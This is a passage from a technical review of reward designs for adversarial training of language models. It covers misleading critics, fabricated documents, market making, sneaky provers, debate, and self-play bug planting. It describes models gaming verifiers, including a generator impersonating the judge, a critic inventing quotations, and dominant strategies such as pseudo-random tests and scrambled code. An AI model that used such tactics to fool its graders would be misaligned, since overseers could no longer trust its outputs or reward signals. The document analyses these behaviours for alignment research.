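| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 82% |

Under the plain flip reward, a critique that works 80% of the time earns four times as much as one that works 20% of the time. With the threshold, the program keeps the first thirty times as often as the second. The threshold removes most lucky successes, but it is poorly suited to a robust answerer. A critique that exposes a real weakness 5% of the time would enter the training data about once in 2,000 tries, so the program could run for a long time and collect almost nothing.

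A critique that passes the test needn't contain a good argument. In one published example, the answerer correctly finds that the mean of the reciprocals of 2, 3 and 5 is 31/90. The critic falsely objects that this is the reciprocal of the sum of the fractions, which would be 30/31. The answerer accepts the objection, works out 31/90 again, and then muddles its final answer through further manipulations. The reward is the same whether the answerer fails in this way or because the critic found a persuasive false step. If the designer wants persuasive false steps, it would help to require several revisions to reach the same wrong answer.

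CDG produced modest gains on ordinary problems. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 51.7% on the harder MATH500. Repeatedly training the same model on its own correct solutions, with the same budget, worked about as well, reaching 87.2% and 50.8%. CDG did better on tasks closer to the game. When the model had to say whether a given step was wrong, its F1 score on MATH500 problems rose from 64.4 to 71.4, compared with 67.4 for the simpler method.

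There is some evidence that the misleading critic contributed. Wang and colleagues' average over all their tests was 42.5 for the original model, 44.1 after CDG training without the misleading critic, and 45.5 after full CDG training. The critic and the answerer also both seem to have learned from the contest, since the second-round answerer was best at resisting the first-round critic and the first-round answerer was worst at resisting the second-round critic. But removing the critic doesn't test its reward, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the flip reward with an alternative. They did vary the learning algorithm, which mattered a lot. With one common method, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 46.0%, below where it started.

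### Perplexity as an error signal

The error rate, the accuracy drop and the flip reward all depend on the answerer giving a wrong answer, which a robust answerer seldom does. Another option is to measure how improbable the correct answer has become, even if the answerer still gives it. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, do this for an answerer that reads retrieved documents, with a generator that fabricates extra ones. (Their own terms are confusing here, since they call the answering model the "generator" and the fabricating model the "attacker".) The generator's reward is the perplexity of the key:

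perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × sum of log P(a_t)]

T is the number of tokens in the key, and P(a_t) is the probability the answerer gives to token t, given the question, the fabrication and the earlier tokens of the key. If the answerer gives every token of the key a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. For a one-token key, it is 1 divided by the token's probability.

Suppose four fabrications reduce the probability of a one-token key from 0.99 to 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. With one attempt each, the answerer will probably be right all four times, so the error rewards will all be 0 and the generator will learn nothing. The perplexities are 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.11, which rank the fabrications correctly. The program can also compute them in one pass through the model without sampling any answers, and both advantages are large when the answerer is robust.

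Perplexity has no upper limit, so a generator trained on the raw number would learn mostly from a few extreme fabrications. For a one-token key, halving the key's probability from 0.9 to 0.45 raises the perplexity by 1.1. Halving it from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the perplexity by 1,000, although the answerer had almost no chance of giving the right answer at either probability. Using the logarithm of the perplexity would help, because each halving then adds the same 0.69.

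Perplexity can also reward gibberish, because it measures only how improbable the key has become, not what the answerer would write instead. A garbled document may lead the answerer to produce garbled text, apologise or begin with "The document", and any of these makes the key's first token improbable without making a false answer more convincing. The same happens if the document leads the answerer to write "the US" where the key says "United States". Zhu and colleagues also compute the perplexity with the fabrication as the only document, so an irrelevant page can score well by leaving out the answer, even if it would do no harm next to a real source.

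Zhu and colleagues don't train on the raw perplexity. For each question they take the fabrication with the highest perplexity and the one with the lowest, and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse samples. Calling the two fabrications w and l, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

As before, π is the trained generator's probability for a text and π_ref is that of the frozen reference model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the generator close to the reference model. Minimising the loss makes w more probable relative to l. The perplexities only determine which fabrication is w and which is l. They don't appear in the loss, so a fabrication with a perplexity of 20 million has no more influence than one with a perplexity of 20.

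DPO solves the problem of scale but not of gibberish. If the fabrication with the highest perplexity in a batch is gibberish, it still becomes w, the preferred one. The reference model gives some protection, and a fluent generator seldom writes gibberish at first, but it would be safer to remove invalid fabrications before choosing the pair. DPO also ignores how far apart the two perplexities are, so at the start of training a pair with perplexities of 1.02 and 1.03 pushes the generator as hard as a pair with 2 and 200. A designer could skip pairs whose perplexities are too close.

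*ATM* used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the answerer. Zhu and colleagues tested it with ten documents per question, five retrieved and five fabricated by a different model, Mixtral-8×7B. Iteration 0 is the answerer after ordinary fine-tuning, before any adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key. Natural Questions consists of real search queries. The answerer saw no PopQA questions during training.

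| Test set | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.26 | 49.53 | 54.21 | 53.74 |
| TriviaQA | 57.81 | 57.83 | 59.77 | 58.15 |
| PopQA | 34.09 | 42.06 | 37.62 | 40.15 |

The gain of about eight points on Natural Questions is substantial, but the gain on TriviaQA was small, and both results are from 2024 with a model that is now weak. The answerer's log loss on new fabrications rose during training, so the generator learned to increase its reward. The loss could have risen because the fabrications became more convincing or only because they became stranger.

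As with the other two systems, the experiments don't show how much the reward contributed. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their generator with an untrained one or with one trained on a different reward. Much of the gain on Natural Questions also depended on an extra term in the answerer's loss. Without that term, the score after three iterations was 48.06.

In *Compete to Complete*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a later system called CARL. Its adversary is a retriever, a model that mostly selects existing Wikipedia passages instead of writing new ones, so there is little risk of gibberish. The retriever is trained to lower the log-probability that the answerer picks the relevant document from a set that also contains distractors. This quantity has no lower limit, but it changes far more gently than perplexity. Puzzlingly, the objective calls for distractors that the retriever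 ranks highly, but the training procedure gives the answerer the documents least similar to the question, which should be easy to dismiss.

CARL averaged 64.7 across seven test sets, compared with 62.0 for RAAT, an earlier adversarial method. Its score of 47.6 on Natural Questions isn't comparable with the 54.21 in *ATM*, because CARL's answerer read three retrieved passages with no planted fabrications. Liu and colleagues didn't compare CARL with *ATM*, so there is no direct evidence on which approach is better.

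### Paying for movement in any direction

Some questions have no answer key, and the best available standard is what a person would conclude after hearing all the arguments. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a reward for this case. For a yes-or-no question it works as follows:

1. The answerer predicts the probability that the person will eventually give to "yes".
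2. The generator reads the question and the arguments so far, and writes an argument meant to change that prediction. It can query the answerer while doing so.
3. The answerer reads the new argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The answerer learns to make every one of its predictions match the person's final probability. The generator's reward in round t is the size of the change it caused:

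reward = |q_(t+1) − q_t|

After training, the developer keeps the answerer and throws the generator away.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.80 and a trader can change the event's probability after buying. Spending $1 on "yes" shares and raising the probability to 1 gives an expected profit of $0.25. Spending $1 on "no" shares, at $0.20 each, and lowering the probability to 0.6 gives an expected profit of $1. The trader can profit by moving the probability in either direction, but moving it against a confident market pays more. Hubinger's reward leaves out this difference and depends only on how far the probability moves. If no argument can move the price further, the price should already reflect every possible argument.

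The reward doesn't depend on which direction the answerer moves, so the generator gets as much for correcting the answerer as for misleading it. An argument that moves the answerer from a mistaken 0.3 to a correct 0.9 earns 0.6, and so does one that moves it back. This suits a designer who wants the answerer to be shown every good argument, but it is less suitable for one who has an answer key and wants misleading text, since the generator may write corrections instead. This matters less as the answerer improves, because an answerer that is already confident of the right answer has little room to move except toward a wrong one.

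Hubinger warns that a generator that plans ahead might release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. Splitting increases the reward only if the pieces move the answerer in different directions. Three arguments that move the answerer from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again earn 0.9, though together they move it only 0.3. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 in three steps of 0.1 earns 0.3, the same as doing it at once. Hubinger proposes making the generator myopic, so that it optimizes only for the current round's reward. In policy-gradient training, a designer can encourage this by crediting each argument only with the movement in its own round, although this doesn't guarantee that the generator won't plan ahead.

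Sampling noise can also cause useless arguments to be rewarded. In Hubinger's design the answerer outputs a probability directly. If a designer instead estimated movement from eight answers before the argument and eight after, with both true rates at one half, a useless argument would earn about 0.20 on average, because every chance difference counts as a gain. The accuracy drop avoids this because chance increases and decreases cancel out on average.

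It is also unclear whether training would settle on the truth. Suppose the question is how many of 100 coins show heads. The models can see all the coins, but the person sees only those the generator reveals and assumes that half the rest are heads. If the generator always reveals every coin, the answerer can predict the true total from the start, and the generator gets no reward. If the generator reveals a random selection, the answerer can't predict what the person will conclude, so its prediction keeps changing and the generator keeps getting reward. A strictly myopic generator wouldn't withhold coins in order to get more reward later. But once the answerer predicts the true total from the start, every argument gets zero reward, so the generator has no incentive to keep revealing every coin.

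The person may also find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case the answerer would learn to predict the mistaken conclusion. Hubinger hopes to reduce this risk through cross-examination, in which the generator can question a saved copy of itself from an earlier round and expose a lie. If lies are always exposed before the end, the answerer learns that they won't affect the person's final view, so they stop changing its prediction. This only works if the generator finds the lie and the person can follow the cross-examination.

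There is little experimental evidence on this. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops a related system in which a market maker posts prices for statements and other language models trade on them until the price settles. For a course in 2024, Holmes built a small version of Hubinger's proposal, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and found that openly available models could play the roles. That version did not yet include reinforcement learning, so Holmes could not test what a generator learns to write when it is rewarded for moving the other model's prediction.

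## Rewards that also check whether the generator's own solution is wrong

When the answerer is a verifier, the generator writes a whole solution and the verifier labels it correct or incorrect, so the right label depends on what the generator wrote. The verifier can err by accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a correct one. Rewarding the generator for any error doesn't work, because it could write correct solutions so clumsily that the verifier rejects them. Rewarding acceptance alone doesn't work either, because the easiest way to get a solution accepted is often to solve the problem correctly.

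To mislead the verifier, the generator has to write a wrong solution and get it accepted. The obvious reward is:

reward = [solution wrong] × [verifier accepts]

The program checks the first bracket by comparing the solution's final answer with the answer key for the original problem. If a robust verifier rejects every wrong solution, this product is 0 whether the generator's solution is right or wrong, so the reward doesn't train the generator to keep writing wrong ones.

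### Helpful and sneaky provers

The approach comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training game for neural networks. In one task, the verifier has to determine whether a small image contains a blue plus sign, but it can look at only part of the image. The prover sees the whole image and sends the verifier a message. The prover's reward rises with the probability that the verifier outputs yes, whether or not the image contains a blue plus. After training, the prover sends the position of the blue plus if there is one, and the verifier confirms it. If there isn't, the prover sends the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejects it.

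The prover in that game can't change the true answer, because the image determines it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, so it controls whether its solution is right. One language model plays two prover roles, depending on the prompt. The helpful prover is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover, which is the generator here, is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training needs the helpful prover because a verifier given only wrong solutions could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

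The sneaky solutions became subtler over several rounds of training. In an early solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a seller has left, the prover speculated about the seller's relatives. A later problem asks how much two flatmates each pay to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet, if a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150, but gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

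Kirchner and colleagues want the trained models to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

They also set two conditions on the prover's reward, r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score for the solution, between 0 and 1, and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise.

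1. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
2. r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

The product reward is q × v, which violates condition 1 when v is 0. Giving 1 + v to solutions that fit the role and 0 to the rest satisfies both conditions.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

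Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the game is at an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In their version, the verifier first commits to a way of judging solutions, and the provers then find their best replies. At equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy. The verifier therefore can't accept any wrong solution, because the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it. The helpful prover's solution must also be right, because otherwise, under condition 1, it could earn more by switching to a right one.

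The game's equilibria depend on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, varying who commits first and when the models see the question. Only two had equilibria that always gave a complete and sound protocol, and in both the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would learn to use any information in them. If both commit at once, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. Training can approximate the verifier-first order by training the verifier, freezing it, and then training the provers against it for many steps, as Kirchner and colleagues do in repeated rounds.

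The theorem guarantees much less for real networks. It assumes that the provers can produce any solution and that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, which may be impossible for a small model. It also describes an equilibrium to which training could converge, but doesn't show that training does so. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

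The match between equilibria and good verifiers also depends on the verifier making no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied the 2021 game with a verifier that may act partly at random and make some errors. They call a protocol valid if its rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting add up to less than 1. In their example, the verifier accepts every true case, and no available prover can get a false one accepted more than five times in eight. This protocol is valid but isn't an equilibrium, because an honest prover gets each of two false cases accepted three times in eight and can raise one of them to five in eight by changing its message.

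The 2021 game also measures the verifier by its average loss, which lets it do badly on rare cases. Hammond and Adam-Day propose scoring the models on their worst case instead and letting the verifier ask questions. They prove that the equilibria of this game do match valid protocols, at least approximately. They tested several protocols on the task of checking Python programs for planted bugs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. All of them did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from two protocols in which the verifier questions one or more provers. The experiments used repeated fine-tuning on successful exchanges, so they didn't directly train for the worst case.

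### Three rewards on the same batch

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. All three use V, the verifier's raw score, which can be any number and is higher for more convincing solutions.

**Signed relative convincingness (SRC)** first subtracts the batch's average score from each score to get a centred score V′:

- if V′ > 0, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't
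- otherwise, the reward is −1

**Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC)** gives V to a solution that fits the role and a fixed penalty to one that doesn't. The researchers set the penalty to −2, below almost all of the verifier's scores.

**Score alone** gives V to every solution, right or wrong, and drops the two roles.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions whose scores average zero, so that the raw and centred scores are the same.

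| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC | CGC | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Right, convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right, unconvincing | −1.6 | −1 | −2 | −1.6 |

SRC breaks condition 1 in this batch because it gives −1 to the unconvincing wrong solution, which fits the sneaky role, and −0.8 to the convincing right solution, which doesn't. It also breaks condition 2, because every wrong solution with a below-average score gets −1. CGC satisfies both conditions as long as every score stays above the penalty. Using the score alone as the reward breaks condition 1, because the convincing right solution gets more than the unconvincing wrong one.

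The practical difference is easier to see after subtracting each column's average, which gives the advantages in a simple policy-gradient update:

| Solution | SRC | CGC | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Right, convincing | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

CGC makes the unconvincing wrong solution more probable, because any wrong solution earns more than the average reward. A sneaky prover trained with CGC can therefore improve its reward quickly by writing wrong solutions of any quality. SRC makes the unconvincing wrong solution less probable and reinforces only the convincing one. This fits the training results of Kirchner and colleagues, in which the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly with CGC but its solutions became convincing more slowly than with SRC.

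SRC has another advantage against a robust verifier. Suppose the verifier firmly rejects four wrong solutions, giving them raw scores of −5, −6, −7 and −8. The product reward would be 0 for each, so the generator would learn nothing. SRC gives 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1, because it depends only on how each score compares with the batch's average. CGC would also rank the four correctly, but each would get less than the −2 given for a right solution, so the designer would have to make that penalty larger.

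### Why the reward that fits the theory trained worse

The researchers judged training by how many steps the sneaky prover needed to make its wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. If the verifier is becoming more robust, this number should rise from round to round. It did with SRC, but with CGC it fell between the first and third rounds and began to rise only from the fifth.

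Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed distinct styles. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's mostly wrong, so a verifier that can recognise which prover wrote a solution hardly needs to check the mathematics. If 90% of helpful solutions and 5% of sneaky ones are right, a verifier that accepts everything in the helpful style and rejects everything else is correct 92.5% of the time. But it would accept every wrong solution from a sneaky prover that copied the helpful style. Anil and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a verifier could reach high accuracy by spotting the prover's "tell" instead of checking the proof.

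There is some evidence for this explanation. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to identify which role had written a solution, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With SRC, the model scored close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With CGC, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

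This shows that the styles differed, but not that the difference caused the poor training. The researchers present the explanation as a hypothesis. They say they may not have tuned CGC well, or its verifier may have needed more rounds. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for SRC, then reused it for CGC. A fairer comparison would tune the mix for both. It could also give the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each role, so that style no longer predicts correctness. A well-trained sneaky prover produces few right solutions, so the program might have to collect them early in each round.

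Human tests suggest that SRC training taught the provers more than the verifier's quirks. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each of the helpful prover's solutions, and the contractors became faster and more accurate over the training rounds. In a smaller pilot with sneaky solutions, accuracy fell, though the researchers say the pilot had design flaws. They ran no human tests on CGC.

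### Training on the verifier's score alone

If the reward is only the verifier's score, the prover can increase its reward by writing better solutions until it finds text that the verifier overrates. Kirchner and colleagues call this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They trained each prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right, then added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

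The prover generally needed more steps to reach this point in later rounds, so the verifier became more robust to this kind of optimisation. It only sometimes became more robust to provers trained with SRC or CGC. Contractors judged the resulting solutions no more accurately in later rounds, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

Rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone could still be useful for testing whether the verifier is a safe reward for an ordinary model, since the prover optimises the score just as an ordinary model would. But it is an inefficient way to produce misleading solutions, because it doesn't favour a wrong solution when a right one scores just as well, which will happen more often as the verifier becomes more robust.

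### Corrupting single steps

A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of the whole. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one against a generator that takes a correct step from a reference solution and tries to corrupt it. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | Verdict | Generator | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
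| Wrong | Accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Rejected | −1 | −1 |

These payoffs satisfy both of Kirchner and colleagues' conditions, because a wrong step always earns the generator more than a right one, and an accepted wrong step earns more than a rejected one. In *SPC*, the generator gets the same penalty for a caught error as for a step that isn't wrong, so training against a robust verifier gives it little incentive to write wrong steps. Juneja and colleagues fix this by giving a reward of 0 for a caught error. But once the generator reliably writes wrong steps and the verifier catches them all, every reward is 0 and learning stops. Replacing the verdict with the verifier's probability that the step is correct would keep some training signal.

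In one example, the generator works on a problem about a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double; if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

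Rules decide whether a step is wrong, without a language model. They compare the step with the reference step for algebraic equivalence, numerical value, units and so on. They also require it to stay fairly close to the original, for example between half and twice its length. As in *SPC*, a valid alternative can still count as an error.

Here too, the verifier might partly learn to recognise the reference solutions' style, because half of its training steps come from those solutions and half are the generator's corrupted steps. Keeping the corrupted steps close to the originals should reduce this risk.

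Juneja and colleagues tested the verifier by using it to guide four other models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest process reward model they compared it with, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which is based on an Indian engineering entrance exam. The gains appear smaller in their published scores, where the simple average is 2.3 points over all twenty comparisons and 3.1 over the four on JEEBench. On MATH500, the test closest to the training data, the new verifier did no better than ReST-MCTS with any of the four models.

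The results were stronger when the verifier supplied the reward for training another model. Gemma-3-12B rose from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% when ReST-MCTS supplied the reward and 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. The verifier still missed some errors, particularly theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. It once accepted the alternating series test for a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their eight-billion-parameter generator struggled to write such errors.

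### Rewriting a fixed answer

In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution so that a weak verifier can follow it. This lowered its accuracy to about 60%, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. The researchers call the difference a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split the work between two models. They first train a solver for accuracy and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it.

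The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer even if that answer is wrong. In the sneaky role, it also sees the answer key and must write a convincing solution with a different answer. Kim and Lee use a modified SRC reward, with the verifier's scores rescaled in each group to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Solution | Sneaky translator | Faithful translator |
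|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fit the role | −2 | −2 |
| Fits the role, score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
| Fits the role, score above average | score | score if the solver is right, −score if it is wrong |

For the sneaky batch above, the rewards would be 1.10, −2, −2 and −2. A correct solution can still tie with a wrong one, but it can no longer get a higher reward, which removes the worst part of SRC's conflict with condition 1.

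Even when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator's reward favors making the answer at least fairly convincing. A convincing translation loses points, but fewer than the 2 lost for a below-average score, because the rescaled score can't exceed 1.73 with four samples per group. The verifier therefore has to catch the error.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the faithful translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit. They changed several details of the original game, including the models and the learning algorithm, and stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their helpful prover also had to write its proof without private reasoning first, which they acknowledge could explain part of the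 lower accuracy. Both systems used Llama 2, an old and weak model.

Keeping the accuracy is also fairly easy, since the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer. The important question is whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with humans. In one discouraging example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator states that 42 books went out on the first day and 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes essentially the same two steps and gives 126. The two texts differ mainly in the final answer, so the verifier has to do the addition itself.

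### A rival in place of an answer key

All of these rewards except score alone need an answer key to tell whether a solution is wrong. In debate training, a second model argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge decides after reading the solution and the argument against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems, using an answer key only to measure the results. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.

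One cycle runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. A critic, which shares the generator's weights but has a different prompt, writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge model, which stays frozen throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

The generator's reward is essentially just the score. The critic is meant to make wrong solutions less convincing, so that the generator gains less from writing them.

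Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
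| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Training with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The gain of two points is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas it declined with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the gain, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Debate was slower, since half of each batch trained the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. It also needed a word limit on critiques, because without one the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

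The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether its critique is true, so even when the solution is right, the critic gets more reward if the judge rejects it. One version of its prompt told it to confirm right solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the generator could reply to the critique, accuracy with the weakened judge recovered almost to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

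If an answer key is available, the designer could reward the critic only for moving the judge towards the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed solutions and found that the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. The same critic learned to classify solutions accurately when its reward depended on its own verdict, so it could recognise errors well enough but had trouble persuading the judge.

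In another experiment, the researchers prompted the generator to give wrong final answers. Training still raised its accuracy to about the same peak, with or without a critic, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to convince the judge. A prompt asking for wrong solutions is therefore not enough to train a sneaky prover. The generator will probably return to correct ones unless its reward also depends on being wrong.

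## Rewards for a generator that writes the questions

When the generator writes the question, there is no clean run to compare with, and the usual reward is 1 − s, where s is the answerer's solve rate. This reward is highest when the answerer never solves the question. An unanswerable question such as "What did the writer of this question eat last Tuesday?" gets a reward of 1, while a clever, valid question that a robust answerer solves 95% of the time gets 0.05. The generator will probably learn to write unanswerable questions first, because they take no skill.

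### Zero reward when every attempt fails

The simplest repair is to give nothing for a question that defeats every attempt:

reward = 1 − s if s > 0, and 0 if s = 0

The generator can't control s exactly. It can only choose a question with some true probability p that one attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and in that case the generator loses the 1 it would otherwise have earned. So:

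expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, so the expected reward peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 0.26.

| True chance of success, p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Unanswerable questions now earn nothing, but so do most of the hardest valid ones. A question that the answerer solves once in a hundred attempts earns 0.07 on average, because all eight attempts usually fail, as they would on an unanswerable question. More attempts help slowly, and the p with the highest average reward falls to 0.17 with 16 attempts and 0.11 with 32.

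The rule also leaves a large loophole, because it rewards questions that can only be answered by guessing. Suppose the generator writes "I have picked north, south, east or west. Which is it?" and sets the key at random. If the answerer guesses evenly among the four, p is 0.25 and the expected reward is 0.65, close to the maximum. Some attempts succeed and some fail, so training makes the lucky guess more probable, which doesn't help the answerer on the next question. Doubling the attempts to 16 wouldn't close the loophole, because the generator could offer six options instead of four.

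The loophole depends on how the answerer guesses. If it named the same direction every time, or always replied "cannot determine", s would be 0 or 1 and the generator would earn nothing. But if a refusal and a wrong answer both earn 0, the answerer earns more on average by guessing. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give a four-way guess an expected reward of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so refusing would earn more.

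### What a very capable generator could do

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse this kind of reward in more depth. They train one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. The answerer sees the tests that its repair must pass. The bug-planting role, which is the generator here, receives:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
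- −0.8 if the answerer repairs it in none or all of eight attempts
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

For valid bugs, this reward is the previous one multiplied by 1.8 and then lowered by 0.8, so the same p maximizes both. Wei and colleagues put the target at around 0.2, close to the 0.26 calculated above.

They then consider what a sufficiently intelligent generator would do, and find strategies that are dominant or nearly so, meaning that they earn the generator its best reward almost regardless of how the answerer plays. If the generator can edit the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the ideal probability. Requiring the test to give the same result on the same code doesn't fix this, because the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the code. Each different repair then gets its own arbitrary verdict. If the designer fixes the tests, the generator can put the random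 failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the answerer can't find it. (The answerer could still make the program worse, though it has no reason to, so Wei and colleagues call this version strong but not technically dominant.)

A "tunnel-vision" generator needs less freedom. It finds one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty and keeps adjusting it. For example, it can use long multiplication and add digits whenever the answerer improves. It can also chain several problems together and require every answer to be right. If the answerer solves each problem 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. To keep the solve rate about the same, the generator needs 13 problems when the answerer reaches 90% and about 67 when it reaches 98%. The questions are valid and the reward stays near its maximum, but the answerer gets only a narrow range of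 problems.

Wei and colleagues don't report that their own model did any of this. They note that a generator unaware of its own situation may never find such strategies, even if it is superintelligent. Still, they conclude that designers shouldn't let self-play run until the generator has fully exploited the rules. They recommend grounding it in large and diverse real data, such as whole code repositories, and keeping it close to the strategy in its original instructions. They also warn against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps learning from current human language, since two models can communicate well in a private code.

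The researchers had the generator work in real repositories and told it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. When they simply asked for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

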